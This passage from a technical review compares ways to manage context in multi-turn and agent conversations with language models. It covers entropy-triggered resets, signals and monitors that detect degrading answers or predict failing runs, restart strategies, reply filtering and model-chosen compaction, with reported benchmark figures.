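The resets can't explain all of this gain. GPT-4o reset only about once every 51 shards, and a question has about six, so at most about 12% of its questions involved a reset. Even if every reset had turned a failure into a success, the score would have risen by only 12 points, not 24. By the same calculation, resets could explain at most 16 of GPT-4.1's 21 points and 21 of GPT-4o-mini's 27.5. Khalid and colleagues took their baseline scores from Laban and colleagues rather than rerunning the baseline, so differences between the two set-ups may explain the rest.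 Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B reset about once per question, so resets could explain their gains.

A smaller test with Llama compared reset triggers on 50 questions per task. On software commands, ERGO gained 12.5 points with 41 resets. Resetting every five shards gained 8.5 points and resetting at random gained 4.5, both with more resets. This is the best evidence that ERGO's timing helps. On database queries, ERGO gained 40 points, compared with 26.1 for the fixed interval, but it also used 96 resets, compared with 44.

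ERGO's entropy estimates are less exact with OpenAI's interface, which reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and most commercial models that reason before answering reveal no probabilities at all. Its rewritten prompt also has the usual drawback of leaving out everything the model said. In a later test on hard sharded problems with GPT-5-mini, *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* found that ERGO beat keeping the full history on all four tasks, but did much worse on three of them than simply removing the model's replies (43.9% against 73.7% on Python functions, for example). That test regenerated only the last reply, so it measures the effect of the rewriting more than the timing of resets.

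### When a model is steadily wrong

Entropy measures a model's confidence, not whether its answer is right. A model that assigns a probability of 0.90 to the wrong total has the same entropy as one that assigns 0.90 to the right total.

Şenol looked for other warning signs in the 100-turn conversations described earlier, where accuracy collapsed under the full history. Three measures need no answer key. Consistency is how often several answers to the same question agree. Coherence is the absence of contradictions between neighbouring reasoning steps, as judged by another model. Stability is how similar the sampled replies are in wording and meaning. The table gives the averages for GPT-4o-mini with the full history.

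| Measure | Early turns | Late turns |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Stability rose as the model failed. Consistency fell slowly, mostly after accuracy had already collapsed, and between turns 6 and 15 it rose while accuracy halved. This makes sense if the model had settled on a wrong total, because answers that start from the same mistake agree with one another.

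Şenol counted a signal as an early warning only if it triggered an alarm before a drop in accuracy did, with few false alarms, in more than one model. No signal met these criteria. The measures that need repeated samples were complete only for GPT-4o-mini, and Şenol didn't test token entropy, the signal ERGO uses, so the result doesn't refute ERGO.

Comparing the model's answer with one from a different context might reveal more. In the ledger example, the full history and the user's entries alone would probably lead to different totals. Şenol's version compared only whether the model was ready to answer in each context, and it detected failures after they had begun. Şenol did not test comparing the answers themselves, which would require an extra call for every check.

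### Why one conversation gives little warning

Even a monitor that could check every answer would have trouble detecting a decline within one conversation. Suppose a model is normally right 80% of the time and the monitor tracks its score over the last 20 answers. Chance alone gives that score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.089. To keep false alarms at 5%, the monitor can raise an alarm only when the score falls below 0.80 − 1.645 × 0.089, or about 0.65. The model's true accuracy has to drop to about 0.56 for the score to fall below that line 80% of the time.

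That calculation assumes the monitor checks only once. A monitor that checks after every turn has more chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a stricter threshold. For 67 checks, Şenol's formula requires a drop of 0.38. Standard drift detectors raise an alarm when a stream of measurements moves away from its normal level. In simulations, they could reliably detect only drops of about 0.5 or more from a single conversation. The planned increases in difficulty in Şenol's tests lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3.

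With the full history, accuracy fell by about 0.5, but the decline began in the first few turns, so the detectors had no normal period to compare it with. In the simulations, pooling 18 conversations let the detectors catch drops as small as 0.1. A company could use pooled results to notice that its service was getting worse, but not to tell which conversation to reset.

### Predicting failure, and the cost of false alarms

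A monitor may do better if it is trained on many past runs. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small model on records of coding agents' runs. It reads the task and the agent's last eight steps and estimates whether the run will fail. The developer chooses what share of good runs the monitor may stop by mistake. At 5%, it caught 30.5% of Qwen3.6-27B's failing runs, and at 25% it caught 68.3%. A rule that only counted steps caught 19.8% and 50.9% at the same settings, so part of the signal is that failing runs tend to be long.

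How the agent restarts after an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. At the 25% setting, the monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of restart, both without the earlier conversation. One started from the original code, and the other also offered the stopped run's code changes, which the agent could inspect, apply or ignore. The published rates imply the following results.

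| Restart | Failing runs rescued, of 114 | Good runs lost, of 80 | Net gain in 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code only | 23 | 22 | 1 (0.2 points) |
| Old changes on offer | 33 | 7 | 26 (5.2 points) |

Restarting from the original code lost almost as many good runs as it rescued. False alarms did much less harm when the agent was offered its old changes, because an agent that had been on the right track could pick up its work again. Offering the old changes used 43.8% more tokens than running each task once, while restarting from the original code used 18.2% more. The tests covered only one set of software repairs.

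A monitor might also be detecting hard tasks instead of bad runs. If the task is beyond the model, a restart will probably fail too. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. The concern is greatest for very early predictions, such as those in *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which predicts failure from a model's internal activations after the first round. The agent has done so little by then that the signal may mostly reflect the task's difficulty.

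A system can avoid discarding correct answers by resetting only when it has no answer. *Dr-DCI* (2026) describes a search agent that restarts its reasoning, but keeps the documents it has found, when it reports that its confidence is low and that it can't determine the answer. None of the 49 runs that met both conditions had a correct answer before the restart, and 17 did afterward. Another 127 runs had low confidence but still gave an answer, and restarting them would have risked losing the 27 answers that were correct.

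### Going by the request

A system doesn't need to detect a mistake if the new request can do without the old replies. Huang and colleagues built a filter that decides, for each message, whether to show the model its earlier replies. A classifier estimates the probability *P* that a judge would prefer the answer written with the full history. Its inputs include the kind of request, the number of turns so far, and numerical representations of the message and the conversation. The filter then subtracts a penalty for length:

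S = P − λ × (length of earlier replies / average length)

The system shows the model its earlier replies only if *S* reaches a threshold. For example, with *P* = 0.5, λ = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.3, *S* is 0.4 when the earlier replies are half the average length, so the model sees them, and 0.1 when they are twice the average length, so it doesn't.

With GPT-5.2, a filter that decides for each message whether to show the model its earlier replies kept over 99% of the performance of always showing the full history, using 87% as many tokens. The saving is modest, and the test measured a judge's preferences in ordinary chats, not how many errors the filter removed. But the filter deletes nothing, so a wrong decision affects one answer and the replies are still available for the next message. A simpler version omits the earlier replies whenever the message is a new request.

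In the system described in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, one model call works out what the user wants from the user's messages alone, and a second compares the model's replies with that description. If the second call finds a problem, the software rebuilds the context from the description and any work that call judged correct. On the sharded tasks, the second call found a problem in 94 to 99% of the turns it checked, so it did little to determine when to reset. The gain came from rebuilding the context, which raised accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7% on 107 database conversations. A version that skipped the first two turns and allowed at most three resets gained almost as much with 41% of the calls.

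The first call must not see the replies, because a model judging whether a conversation has gone wrong can be misled by the same mistakes as the model that made them. When the researchers let the first call read the replies, accuracy on hard maths problems fell from 80% to 40%, below the 60% that the model scored with the full history and no checking. These were single runs on small sets of problems.

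### Letting the model choose

Unlike a token counter, the model doing the work can tell whether it is in the middle of a step. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, the software regularly asks the model whether to compact its context and gives it a short list of conditions. During a web search, the model should compact only if it has finished a step, can reduce what matters to three to five facts, has made progress since the last summary, and isn't stuck. The model must support its answers with quotations from the transcript.

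The table gives average accuracy on three sets of search questions. The fixed rule compacted at 30% of the context window.

| Model | No compaction | Fixed rule | Model's choice, with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6 | 41.5 | 46.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6 | 59.3 | 63.9 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9 | 54.7 | 59.2 |

Each question cost 46 to 58% less when the model chose when to compact than with no compaction. Without the list of conditions, GLM-4.7-Flash scored only 41.0%, no better than with the fixed rule. The tests covered only open models. GLM-4.7-Flash could choose to compact only after 40,000 tokens, but the software forced a summary at 38,400, so the model had almost no chance to choose first. Something other than timing may therefore explain part of its gain.

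On competition maths, the method beat summarising at fixed intervals by 1.5 to 7.2 points on average, while using a similar number of tokens. Li and colleagues also report larger gains, of up to 18.1 points, over a model that stopped after 16,000 tokens, but these come partly from letting the model work longer.

Training can also teach a model when to compact. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (*AutoCompact*, 2026) found that Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely compacted before it had to, even when its instructions included rules for doing so. They had a stronger model correct its decisions, summaries and next steps during 1,052 runs, trained it on the results, and then rewarded it for solving tasks. Before training, the model solved 30.4% of a set of real software bugs with its full history, and 31.7% when it followed a list of conditions like the one above. After training, it solved 39.6%.

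Most of that gain seems to come from the model getting better at programming. When Zhang and colleagues ignored the trained model's requests to compact and let it continue with its full history, it did 19.9% worse on a budget of $0.10 per task but only 1.9% worse on a budget of $4.00. In these tests, well-timed compaction mainly let the agent finish more work before the budget ran out.
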